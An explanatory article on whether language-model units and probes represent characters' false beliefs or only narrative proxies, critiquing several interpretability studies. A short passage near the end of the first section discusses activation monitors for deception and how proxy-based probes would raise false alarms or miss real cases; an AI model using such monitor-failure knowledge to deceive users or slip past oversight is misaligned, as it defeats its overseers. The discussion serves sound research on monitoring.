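# Belief-Specific Representations and Narrative Proxies in Language Models

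## False beliefs, internal units and the two explanations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When the text is a story, a good prediction often depends on what a character believes, because people act on their beliefs even when they are wrong. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states "theory of mind", and researchers now look for signs of it inside language models as well as in their answers. They have found internal units whose values differ depending on whether a character's belief is true or false. It is unclear whether these units represent the belief itself, because the two kinds of story also differ in other ways. For example, a mistaken character has usually missed an event. Whether a model has beliefs of its own is a separate question.

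### The false-belief task

The usual test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote a text version for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In one story, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back to continue reading, and the story ends with an unfinished sentence about where he thinks the book is. The correct next word is "box". In the matching true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the correct word is "basket".

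Each trial has a world state w, a character's belief b, and a label f (for "false"), which is 1 when b differs from w and 0 when they match. In both versions of Sean's story, w is "basket", while b is "box" in the first version and "basket" in the second. If f is 1, Sean is wrong, but f doesn't specify where he will look. A unit could therefore follow f across many stories without representing where any character thinks an object is. Because w is the same in both versions, b and f change together, so a difference in the unit's activity between the versions cannot show which of the two it follows.

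Careful story design does rule out some simple strategies, such as repeating the most recently mentioned location. To prevent this strategy from scoring well, Trott and colleagues made 16 versions of each of 12 stories, mentioned each location twice, and varied which one came first and which came last. GPT-3 favoured the right location in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for the human participants who passed the attention checks. But the wording of the final sentence also had a separate effect. GPT-3 leaned towards the book's original location when the sentence said what Sean "thinks", and towards its actual location when it said that he "goes to get the book". The word "thinks" apparently appears with false beliefs often enough in ordinary text for a model to learn the association.

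Trott and colleagues allow that success on the task could mean either that the model implicitly represents beliefs or that the task is a poor measure of the ability to do so. More answers of the same kind will not show which reading is right, which is one reason to look at the model's internal states.

### What researchers read and change inside a model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Box" may be a single token, while a rarer word such as "photoperiodism" may take several. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token position has an activation vector, a long list of numbers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write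 the step like this, leaving out normalisation:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the activation after that layer's attention module adds its output. Attention mainly moves information between token positions, and the second module, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), mostly transforms that information. Attention lets the vector at the last word of Sean's story depend on the phrase "while he is away", several sentences earlier.

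A **unit** is one coordinate of the activation vector at a given layer, such as the 700th number after layer 20. If that number tends to be higher after false-belief stories than after true-belief ones, the unit responds to the trial label. *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023), the first neuron-level study of this kind, calls units "artificial neurons" or "embedding dimensions", as do some other papers. A single unit often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated, so researchers also study directions, which combine many units with different weights, and subspaces, which are small sets of directions.

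A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Suppose we follow Sean's story with the statement "The book is in the box" and record the activation at the last token. From that activation, a probe could predict either whether the statement is true according to Sean (the protagonist label) or whether it is true in the story (the oracle label). In the false-belief version, the two labels differ. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on both labels.

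**Steering** changes the activation h to h + αd while the model runs, where d is a direction and α sets the strength. A common choice of d is the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts. One could subtract the average for true-belief stories from the average for false-belief stories, add the result during Sean's true-belief story, and see whether the model's output changes from "basket" to "box".

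An **interchange intervention** copies an activation from one run into another. The experimenter stores the activation at the last token of the false-belief version, then puts it in the same place during a run of the true-belief version. If the answer changes to "box", something in that vector controls the answer. Because the whole vector carries much more than Sean's belief, a narrower version copies only the part in a chosen subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace, h is the original activation and h_donor is the stored one, the new activation is h − Ph + Ph_donor, and everything outside the subspace stays the same. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give an example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A model processes "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. When they copy in one small slice of activation from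 a similar item in which the colour is red, the answer changes to "red".

### Why decoding a label does not show that the model uses it

A probe with high accuracy shows that someone can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model's own later layers do so. The information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have found a feature that correlates with the label, as word frequency does with part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes the same objection, that correlations are easy to find and do not guarantee that an activity pattern specifically represents the state of affairs in question.

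There is evidence that this happens in practice. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment by Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property. The property was therefore useless for the model's task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations. Other researchers have found that probes can learn a good deal even from the activations of networks with random weights.

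One common safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy, known as selectivity. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That seems too generous for false-belief stories, because the label f usually correlates with unseen events and random labels do not. A probe that had learned only to detect that something happened out of sight would score high on f and low on the random labels, and so would pass the selectivity test.

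Interventions come closer to showing that a model uses a representation, but each kind has a weakness. Researchers can delete the direction that a probe relies on and check whether the model's answers get worse. If they don't, the model may have relied on a redundant copy of the information. Steering may shift several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. A search for a subspace that produces the desired swap may succeed only because it is flexible, so Steele and colleagues allow only linear subspaces and compare each result with that of a random subspace.

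Even a flawless intervention does not establish what a representation is about. If a model answers "box" because it represents that Sean was away, damaging that representation will make its answer worse. This shows that the representation is causally important, even though it represents Sean's absence and not his belief.

### The two explanations

Let h be an activation, and let n stand for the features of a story other than the belief: its wording, its events, the real location w, and whether anything happened out of a character's sight. On the first explanation, h carries information about b even when n is held fixed:

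I(h; b | n) > 0

The notation comes from information theory. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an attempt to measure how much a representation R tells us about a label T, which is the drop in uncertainty, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). Uncertainty here is the entropy H(T) = −Σ p(t) log p(t). With base-2 logarithms it is one bit for a label with two equally likely values, and an activation that always settles the label supplies that whole bit. The conditional version is

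I(h; b | n) = H(b | n) − H(b | h, n)

Among stories that match on every feature in the list n, you may still be uncertain about what the character believes. If seeing the activation reduces that uncertainty, the activation contains information about the belief that the listed features do not.

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to estimate how much information an activation adds to a set of baseline features. One probe receives the baseline features and a vector of zeros in place of the activation. Another receives the same features and the real activation. The second probe's improvement over the first estimates the added information that a probe of that type can use. Here, the baseline would be n.

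On the second explanation, the apparent signal comes from n. A unit responds differently to the two kinds of story, or a probe predicts f well, because h tracks some other feature that coincides with f in the test items. When that feature is held fixed, h carries no information about the belief. An internal state of this kind is a narrative proxy.

I(h; b | n) can never exceed H(b | n), the uncertainty about the belief that remains once n is known. In Sean's pair no uncertainty remains, because the book's location and whether Anna moved it behind his back together determine what he thinks. I(h; b | n) is therefore zero whatever the model does, and adding more pairs of this kind would not help. The experimenter needs stories that share n and differ in b. For example, Anna might move the book unseen in both stories but tell Sean about it in only one, though the telling is then a new feature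 that the experimenter has to balance with further stories. However, n cannot include every feature of a story, because the full text of a clear story always settles what its characters believe. A claim that a unit represents belief is therefore relative to the features the experimenter controlled.

Narrative proxies come in two forms, and they need different tests.

**Cues particular to the test stories.** In Sean's story, the cue is an unseen event. Zhu and colleagues use a story about a barista named Noor, whose coworker swaps the milk in her pitcher. Its two versions differ only in whether Noor "sees" or "does not see" the swap, so a unit that responded to a negated verb of seeing would distinguish them perfectly. Researchers can address this by varying the cue and the belief independently. A unit that represents the belief should respond when the character is mistaken for some other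 reason, and should not respond when the cue appears but the character is right.

A unit that responds to false beliefs may represent any frame that departs from reality. A frame is the context in which a stated value holds. For example, a flower can be red in reality and purple in a portrait. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) argue in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that language models handle pictures, beliefs, the past and hypotheticals with one shared mechanism, in which belief is "not specially separated". If they are right, a unit could respond to Sean's false belief in the same way that it responds to an outdated photograph.

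Balancing cues will not expose this second form. Let c be the value that some frame other than reality gives to an object. If Sean's belief is the only such frame in the story, c equals b, so a general representation of c carries information about b even after we have fixed every unseen event and every verb of seeing, and it passes the test I(h; b | n) > 0. Adding c to the list n does not help, because b then cannot vary. The experimenter needs another kind of item, such as a photograph that still shows the book in the box when nobody is mistaken, and has to check whether the same units or subspace serve the same function there. A belief-specific representation must therefore vary with the belief when the other features are fixed, and must not serve the same function for representations that involve no mind.

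The two forms also imply different levels of ability in the model. A model that relies on a negated verb will fail as soon as a story uses different wording. A model with a general representation of frames keeps Sean's version of events separate from the facts and can answer questions about both, but it does so without using anything specific to minds.

Specificity in this sense is a matter of degree. A subspace might fully control answers about beliefs but only partly control answers about photographs. It might also be used for pictures and hypotheticals but not for the past, or have one part shared with other frames and another used only for beliefs. Experiments can measure how far the effect transfers from beliefs to each of the other frames, and reporting only "specific" or "not specific" would lose most of that information.

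### Why the answer matters

Jamali and colleagues say their units' responses suggest that models can represent another's perspective, and they draw a parallel with single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex. This interpretation requires the first explanation to be true. If the units track unseen events, they show that the model represents something a reader would need to work out the belief, but not that it represents the belief itself. If they track frames in general, the model separates a character's view from the facts, but the units are weak evidence for anything specific to theory of mind.

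Mistaking a proxy for a belief matters more when probes are used for monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe systems that read a model's activations as it runs and raise an alarm at signs of, for example, malicious intent. A developer might also want to know when a model represents its user as mistaken, since a model trying to deceive someone would have reason to track that person's false beliefs. A probe that had learned to detect unseen events would raise false alarms whenever a user had missed something trivial, and would miss users who believed a lie told to them directly. A probe for frames in general might raise an alarm during any conversation about a novel. High accuracy on standard false-belief stories would not reveal either failure, because the proxies and the false belief occur together in those stories.

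## Neurons that respond differently to true-belief and false-belief stories

The claim that language models have units for other people's beliefs grew out of an experiment on human brains. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded from single neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 patients who were awake for surgery to implant deep brain stimulators. Earlier imaging studies had linked this region, near the front of the brain, to thinking about other minds. The patients listened to short stories and answered a question about each. Of the 212 neurons the team isolated, 49 (23%) showed activity that reliably differed between true-belief and false-belief stories.

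Two members of that team, Mohsen Jamali and Ziv Williams, later worked with Jing Cai to run a similar test on language models. They reused the stories and described the results as parallel to those in humans. The strength of this parallel depends on what each experiment compared.

### What the human experiment controlled for

In a typical false-belief story, the patient and a man called Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the patient moves the jar to a cupboard. In the true-belief version, the patient opens the jar after Tom leaves but doesn't move it. Both versions end by asking where Tom thinks the jar is. The team took each neuron's firing rate over one second, starting 200 milliseconds into the question, and trained a linear classifier on 80% of the trials to predict whether each of the remaining trials was true-belief or false-belief. Using the 49 neurons together, the classifier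 was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tom thinks the jar is on the table in both versions, so the content of his belief (b in the previous section's notation) stays the same. The jar's real location (w) changes, and so does the label for a mismatch between the two (f). A neuron that represented only where Tom thinks the jar is would respond identically in both versions. The 49 neurons might respond to f, or to something simpler, such as whether the jar moved.

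The experiment tested this directly with photographs. The patient takes a picture of the jar on the table, then either moves the jar or leaves it there, and has to say where the jar is in the picture. If the jar has moved, the picture is out of date in the same way as Tom's belief, but nobody is mistaken. Of the 212 neurons, 46 responded differently to accurate and outdated pictures, and 11 of those were among the 49 that distinguished true from false beliefs. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about 49 × 46 / 212 = 10.6 neurons. A classifier trained on the belief stories scored 50% on the picture stories, which is chance.

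In another comparison, the jar moves to the cupboard in both versions, but in one Tom watches through a window, so w is the same and b changes. The same neurons distinguished these versions with 77% accuracy, so they were not responding only to the jar being moved.

The original study compared beliefs with a non-mental representation, and the results suggest that the neurons respond to something about people. It is less clear that they respond to beliefs. In all of these false-belief stories, a person has missed a relevant event. A neuron that responded to the missed event would distinguish both the standard and the window versions but be unaffected by photographs, just like a neuron that responded to the false belief. To separate the two, the team would have needed stories in which Tom misses the move but hears about it later, or sees everything and is then deceived.

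Jamali and colleagues also checked whether the neural signal was related to the patients' understanding. The classifier was right on 72% of the trials that patients answered correctly and on only 56% of those they got wrong. This connects the neurons' activity to the patients' answers, though only as a correlation.

### The same stories in a language model

In the model study, Jamali and colleagues kept the belief stories but dropped the photograph comparison. One of their stories mentions a photograph, but the question after it is about a character's belief. They also asked the models factual questions about each story, such as where the apple is now, but used these only to score answers, not to compare activations.

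The study used 76 trials in 38 pairs. The two stories in each pair had nearly the same wording and the same number of words, and were followed by the same question. The models came from four open families (Falcon, LLaMa, Pythia and GPT-2). The largest had 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers tested the models with unfinished sentences such as "Charles will look for the wallet on the" and checked which of two candidate words had the higher probability. On average, the models were right on 68% of belief questions after true-belief stories and 70% of factual questions. After false-belief stories, they were right on only 52% of belief questions, with individual models ranging from 26% to 69%. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer scored at or below chance on false beliefs.

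For the activations, the procedure was as follows:

1. Feed the model a story and its question, and record the output of every layer at every token.
2. Discard the story's tokens and average each unit's values over the tokens of the question. Each unit then has one number per trial.
3. Compare the unit's 38 numbers from true-belief trials with its 38 numbers from false-belief trials, using a Mann-Whitney U test.
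4. Count the unit as responsive if the test gives p < 0.05.
5. Work out the percentage of responsive units in each layer, and take the layer with the highest percentage to represent the model.

The Mann-Whitney test counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. With two groups of 38, there are 1,444 possible comparisons, so the expected count is 722 if the groups don't differ. The standard deviation of the count is √(38 × 38 × 77 / 12), or about 96, and a unit passes when its count is more than about 189 away from 722. This is a fairly modest difference, since a randomly chosen false-belief story only has to give a higher value than a randomly chosen true-belief story about 63% of the time, or 37% if the unit responds in the opposite direction.

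In Falcon-40b, 6.3% of the units in layer 25 passed, the highest figure for any model. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMa model reached 5.6% in layer 19. Models with at least 12 billion parameters averaged 3.9%, and the smaller ones averaged 0.6%. Responsive units were almost absent from the early layers and most common in the middle and later ones.

The researchers also trained a probe on all the units of a layer at once, using logistic regression, which adds up the units' values with learned weights. They kept both stories of each pair together in either the training or the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a story from training. Averaged over all layers and 100 random splits, accuracy was 81% for Falcon-40b, 75% for the large models and 67% for the small ones. It fell to 55% when they shuffled the words of each story.

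### How many units would pass by chance

At a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of units unrelated to the label should pass the test by chance. The model study did not correct for the number of units it tested. In a layer of 8,000 units, about 400 would pass by chance, while a result of 6.3% would mean that 504 passed. The large models' average of 3.9% is below 5%, even though it comes from the best layer of each model. Based on these figures, the whole finding could be noise.

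I don't think that follows. The Mann-Whitney test assumes the 76 values are independent, but they come in pairs with nearly identical text.

 Suppose a unit's values for the two versions of story i are

x_i = s_i + e_i and y_i = s_i + e′_i

where s_i is whatever the versions share (the wallet, the shop, the question) and e_i and e′_i are what is particular to each. When we subtract one group's average from the other's, the shared part cancels out. The test doesn't take this into account, and expects the averages to differ by as much as they would if the 76 stories were all unrelated. If ρ is the correlation between the two versions, the real variance of the difference is only 1 − ρ times what the test assumes. For roughly normal values, the chance of a false pass is then about

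2Φ(−1.96 / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ = 0 this gives the familiar 5%. With ρ = 0.3 it gives 1.9%, with ρ = 0.5 it gives 0.6%, and with ρ = 0.8 it gives about 0.001%. The pairs share most of their words and the whole of the question, so the correlation is probably high for many units. If so, 3.9% is well above what chance would produce.

Other features of the analysis have the opposite effect. Units in a layer tend to vary together, so an accidental difference between the two sets of stories can put many of them over the threshold at once. This does not change the expected percentage, but it makes the percentage in any one layer much less stable. Choosing the best layer then favours layers whose percentages are high by chance. Large models benefit more from this because they usually have more layers to choose from, so some of the gap between 3.9% and 0.6%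 could come from the selection.

A better benchmark comes from swapping labels within pairs. If the label makes no difference to the activations, we can exchange "true" and "false" in any pair without changing what we should expect to see. One would toss a coin for each of the 38 pairs, swap the labels where it lands heads, and repeat the entire analysis, including the choice of the best layer. There are 2³⁸ possible assignments, about 275 billion, but 10,000 random ones would be enough. The p-value for the model's percentage is

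p = (1 + number of swapped runs that equal or beat the real result) / (1 + number of swapped runs)

Every swapped run has the same pairs, correlations between units and choice of layers as the real run, so the benchmark accounts for all three together.

The human study controlled for chance more carefully. It estimated a classifier's chance performance by shuffling the trial labels, and used a threshold of 0.025 to account for testing both beliefs and pictures. About five of the 212 neurons would pass that threshold by chance, and 49 did. The model study compares its 6.3% with the human study's 23%, but the gap has no clear meaning because the studies used different tests and different numbers of trials.

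### What shuffling the words removes

For their own benchmark, Jamali and colleagues shuffled the words of each story, kept the question intact and repeated the analysis. The percentage of responsive units fell significantly in the large models (p = 0.002) but did not change significantly in the small ones (p = 0.16). This is further evidence that the large models' percentages are more than noise.

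The shuffled stories also suggest that the probe was not just detecting particular words. After shuffling, Ned's story still contains "unaware", and Mary's still contains "fish" and "wasn't". If such words were enough, the probe should have kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 55%. However, scrambled text is very unlike what a model normally processes, so shuffling may also disrupt how the model handles individual words.

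But this control can't isolate belief, because shuffling the words of Charles's story removes the wallet's fall and Charles's absence along with his false belief. A unit that responded to any of the three would lose its signal. The probe's drop from 75% to 55% has the same limitation. It shows only that the signal depends on the narrative, which every explanation under discussion already assumes.

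A control that separates the explanations has to keep the narrative the same and change the belief. The window comparison in the human study comes closer to this, because the jar moves in both versions and only Tom's view of it changes.

### What else differs between the paired stories

The model study prints three of its 38 story pairs. In the first, Mary puts something in a jewelry box and her son opens it. In the second, wind blows an apple off a tree after Ned helped photograph it. In the third, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter and comes back for it. The table compares the two versions of each story. Where an entry has a slash, the false-belief version comes first.

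| Feature | Mary's jewelry box | Ned's apple | Charles's wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the character believes (b) | jewelry in both | tree / ground | counter in both |
| What is really the case (w) | fish / jewelry | ground in both | floor / counter |
| Something changes place | yes in both | yes in both | yes / no |
| Incongruous contents | fish in a jewelry box / none | none | none |
| Words of seeing or not knowing | "wasn't looking" / "sees" | "unaware" / "see" | none in either |
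| Candidate answers in the story | two / one | two in both | two / one |
| The character misses a relevant event | yes / no | yes / no | yes / no |

The stories about Mary's son and Charles don't fit well with the idea that these units represent what a character believes. Mary's son expects jewelry in both versions of his story, and Charles thinks his wallet is on the counter in both versions of his. Only Ned's belief changes. A unit that represented only the content of the belief would respond differently to the two versions of Ned's story, but not to those of the other two. The test selects units whose responses differ in the same direction across all three stories, so it is better suited to finding f, the mismatch, than b.

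It is also suited to finding whatever correlates with f. One feature in the table, the missed event, separates all three pairs as well as the mismatch does. Detecting it takes some understanding, because the reader isn't told that Charles didn't see the wallet fall and has to infer it from the fact that he was leaving the shop. A unit that tracked missed events would still be a narrative proxy.

A probe could separate the true-belief and false-belief stories with even less. A simple score could give a story one point if it suggests two candidate answers, add one point if it contains an expression of ignorance such as "unaware" or "wasn't looking", and subtract one point if it describes the character as seeing the event. The false-belief and true-belief versions then score 2 and −1 for Mary, 2 and 0 for Ned, and 1 and 0 for Charles. Labeling every story with a positive score as false-belief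 classifies all six correctly without referring to anyone's beliefs. Logistic regression computes this kind of weighted sum, and could do so here if the model's activations encoded the three features separately.

Of course, it is easy to find a rule that fits six stories, and the probe had to work on pairs it had never seen. But a cue doesn't have to be present in every pair to give the published accuracies. If a cue identifies both stories correctly in a fraction q of the pairs, and the probe does no better than a coin toss on the rest, its expected accuracy is

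q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

Falcon-40b's 81% would need a cue that works in 62% of the pairs, and the small models' 67% would need one that works in 34%. Words about seeing and not knowing distinguish the stories in two of the three printed pairs. The printed examples don't show whether such words are as common in the other 35 pairs, but the 81% result doesn't rule it out.

### A label that small models carry but do not use

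The small models' result alone is a problem for the belief interpretation. A probe could predict the type of story from their activations 67% of the time, even though these models answered false-belief questions at or below chance and, on average, only 0.6% of units passed in their best layers.

The small models might represent the character's false belief but fail to use it when they complete the sentence. Or their activations might carry features such as "unaware" and "fell", which are enough for the probe but not for a model that has to work out where Charles will look. The results don't show which explanation is right. Successful decoding alone is not evidence that a model can reason about beliefs, since it occurs in models that show no such ability on these stories.

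Jamali and colleagues describe the decoding analysis as a way to examine whether the units' selectivity is causally related to performance, but decoding alone cannot determine that. They also report that the responsive units of Falcon-40b differed more between the two kinds of story on trials that the probe classified correctly than on trials it got wrong (0.60 against 0.25 standard deviations), and take this to mean that the units predict the model's theory-of-mind performance. However, this comparison sorts trials by whether the *probe* was right, and the probe uses those same units' activity as input, so it would be expected to do better where the units differed more. The human study sorted trials by whether the patient was right, and the equivalent for a model would be to sort them by whether the model's own answer was right.

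### The case for the belief reading

The design still has strengths, and Jamali and colleagues base their argument on them. The scenarios vary, so a unit has to respond similarly to a hidden fish, a fallen apple and a missing wallet. The two versions in each pair have the same length and almost the same words, which removes many trivial differences. The activations come only from the question, which is identical in both versions. From this they conclude that the models sort the stories into true and false beliefs, "thereby encoding the perspective of others".

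The variety of scenarios is the best part of the argument. In the printed pairs, it prevents any single expression or event from marking every false belief, which 38 stories about moved objects would not have done. But variety cannot separate false belief from a feature that accompanies it in every scenario, and in all three printed scenarios the mistaken character missed something.

Using only the question's tokens is a weaker control than it seems, because attention can carry the fact that Ned was unaware into those tokens as easily as it can carry what he believes. Repeating the test with the factual question about the apple's real position, instead of the belief question, would have been more informative. Units that still distinguished the stories just as well would be responding to the story in general, not to a question about Ned's mind.

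The remaining argument is that the percentage of responsive units rises with a model's size and with its accuracy on false beliefs. The researchers fit an exponential curve to this relationship, but the uncertainty in its exponent is large (6.1 ± 4.4). More importantly, larger models are better at many things. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 models on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks about implied meaning in conversation. Accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68, and larger models did better on both. A model that follows stories more closely would probably have more units that register missed events and also answer more false-belief questions correctly, even if it did not use those units to answer.

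### Later reviews and newer models

The model study is a preprint, and its authors promised to release their code once a journal accepted it, but it has become a standard reference. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) lists it among the positive claims about theory of mind in these systems. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as demonstrating that specific neurons in deeper layers correlate closely with theory-of-mind performance. This overstates the result, which was a correlation across models between accuracy and the percentage of units that passed the test, with one point for each model. The correlation does not show whether any particular unit is active when a model answers correctly.

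In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested whether units chosen in a similar way affect a model's answers. They studied 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They selected units by comparing 10 false-belief stories with 10 stories about outdated photographs, the kind of control that the 2023 study left out. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and measured the language models' accuracy on three collections of false-belief questions. Accuracy fell no more than when they zeroed randomly chosen units or the units with the lowest activation. Zeroing units selected with arithmetic problems reduced accuracy on the false-belief questions more than zeroing the supposed theory-of-mind units.

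This is a reason not to treat a difference in activation as evidence of a function, but it doesn't refute the 2023 result. Jamaa and colleagues compared beliefs with photographs rather than true beliefs with false ones, and they used only 10 stories of each kind, so their selection may have been noisy. They recommend using a larger and broader set of stories.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used such a set, generating 100 new stories for each condition with OpenAI's GPT-5 from materials that had worked in brain-imaging studies. Where the stories came in exact pairs, they used a paired test, which avoids the mismatch in the 2023 analysis. They report causal evidence for units involved in theory of mind, though they call their overall evidence suggestive. Earlier work with a very small set of stories had found little such causal evidence. They compared stories that require reasoning about mental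 states with stories that don't, so the units they selected could respond to desires, intentions or the mere presence of a person with a point of view, and need not distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

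## Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu and colleagues looked for what a character believes, not just whether she is mistaken. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained probes to predict whether the character believes it. They then shifted the model's activations along directions taken from the probes, which improved its answers to false-belief questions. Other researchers have since reported larger improvements with a simpler method.

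The labels in this work exclude several proxies that would predict the trial type. The steering results are harder to interpret, because steering can also improve answers to false-belief questions by making a model prefer outdated information or by making it better at two-option questions in general.

### What the two labels depend on

The stories come from BigToM, a collection that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 fill in 200 templates, each with a character, a desire, an initial state of the world and an event that changes it. In the last sentence, the character either notices the event or doesn't.

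In Noor's story, a customer has asked for oat milk, and the coworker replaces it with almond milk. With two versions of the story and two possible statements, there are four items:

| Story version | Statement names | Oracle label | Protagonist label | Labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | true | true | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | false | false | yes |
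| Noor does not see it | almond milk | true | false | no |
| Noor does not see it | oat milk | false | true | no |

The oracle label is true whenever the statement names the almond milk, regardless of what Noor saw. A probe could therefore predict the label from which milk the story introduced last, without tracking what is in the pitcher.

In many BigToM stories, a probe might be able to label the statement correctly without using the story. The event is usually a mishap, such as a monkey eating the ripe mangoes, a wave damaging the coral, or a cat crushing the tomatoes. Statements about the new state therefore tend to be bad news, and a probe could score well by detecting their tone. Training the same probe on statements without their stories would show how much of the oracle accuracy comes from the statements alone.

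The protagonist label is harder to predict from a single part of the text, because it depends on both the statement and the clause about seeing. "Almond milk" is true for Noor in one version and false in the other, so the statement alone predicts the label no better than chance. The clause alone does no better, since each version has one true statement and one false one.

Whether the labels agree depends only on the seeing clause. Agreement is the same variable as the trial type in the previous section, and a probe could predict it by detecting the words "does not see".

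We can write this compactly. Let m be +1 if the statement names the new state and −1 if it names the old one, and let s be +1 if the character saw the change and −1 if she didn't. Counting "true" and "agree" as +1, we get

oracle = m, protagonist = m × s, agreement = s

The protagonist label thus rules out recency, the tone of the statement, the unseen event and the negated verb as explanations on their own, but not combinations of them. A model that matched "does not see" with good news and "sees" with bad news would produce the right label in most of these stories. The label also doesn't rule out a general representation of frames, because a photograph of the pitcher taken before the swap would fit the same statement as Noor's belief.

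### What a linear probe can combine

Zhu and colleagues used logistic regression, as Jamali and colleagues did. Its simplicity is useful here because a probe that only adds weighted values cannot multiply m by s.

Suppose an activation carries m and s as separate features but not their product. The probe's score is then w₁m + w₂s + c. To match the protagonist label, the score must be positive when m and s are both +1 or both −1, and negative when they differ. The two scores in each pair add up to 2c, so c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible for any choice of weights. So if a linear probe predicts the protagonist label perfectly, the model must have already combined the two cues in the activation.

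An imperfect score is less informative, because a probe with only the separate cues can still get three of the four items right, for example by labeling every statement true except "almond milk" when Noor didn't see the swap. Accuracy on this label therefore has to be compared with 75% as well as 50%. Zhu and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a probe and got higher accuracy, but a network can do the multiplication itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the model.

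They also trained a joint probe, which sorts items into four classes, one for each row of the table. They say the heads it reads encode both perspectives jointly, including whether the two match. But the rows are the corners of a square with sides m and s, and a linear four-way classifier can separate the corners perfectly by scoring them as m + s, m − s, −m + s and −m − s. The joint probe could therefore reach 100% accuracy on activations that encode m and s separately, without combining them. It is weaker evidence of a belief representation than the two-way protagonist probe, even though its task looks harder.

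### What the probes found

The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Attention heads move information between token positions. Zhu and colleagues probed each head at the last token of the statement.

Many heads in all but the earliest layers predicted the oracle label, and the best averaged 97.8% accuracy. Most heads predicted the protagonist label no better than guessing, and only a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%.

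The 80% figure is slightly too high. When the researchers repeated the analysis over 100 random splits of the data, the ten best heads averaged between 76.5% and 78.3%. All ten were significantly above 75% after a correction for ten comparisons. But these heads were the best of 1,024, and after correcting for 1,024 comparisons, only six would have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold. The splits also reuse the same stories, which makes the p-values too small.

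Separate cues also allow 75% accuracy, so the distribution of errors matters. A probe that gets three of the four items right would be perfect on one version of the stories and at 50% on the other. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief ones. The weaker version could have switched between splits, which would even out the averages, but then each version's accuracy would have varied by about 25 points around its average. The published confidence interval for true-belief stories implies a spread of only about 6 points. So the head probably carries some information about the combination of statement and sight, although the probe still gets more than one item in five wrong.

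Mistral's own answers were much less accurate than this. It answered 95% of belief questions correctly after true-belief stories and 33% after false-belief ones. Some of its heads therefore carried information about Noor's perspective that its answers did not reflect, much as in the small models of the previous section. So few heads carried the protagonist label possibly because the statement in the probing prompt does not indicate that it should be judged from Noor's point of view.

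### Steering Mistral's answers

To find out whether the model could use these representations, Zhu and colleagues changed them while it answered. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to each head's output. Here θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength. They compared several directions on the questions about what the character believes:

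| Direction added | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering along the joint probe's direction doubled false-belief accuracy, while steering along a random direction left it at 33%. Disturbing the chosen heads is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

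But the correct answer is always the old state of the world after a false-belief story and the new state after a true-belief story. A direction that made Mistral favour old states regardless of what Noor saw would therefore also raise false-belief accuracy and lower true-belief accuracy.

Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate how much of the gain such a preference could explain. Suppose each story gives the model a noisy amount of evidence for the old state, and the model answers with the old state when the evidence exceeds a threshold. How well the model distinguishes the two versions is then

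d′ = Φ⁻¹(false-belief accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(1 − true-belief accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Before steering, d′ is about 1.2. If we keep it there and lower the threshold until true-belief accuracy drops to 85%, false-belief accuracy rises to 57%. A simple shift of preference would thus produce about 24 of the 33 points gained. With roughly 100 stories in each condition, the standard error on the observed 66% is about 5 points, so the remaining 9 points are suggestive at best. Some of the steered model's true-belief errors were also answers in an invalid format, which would make the real shift smaller and the unexplained part larger.

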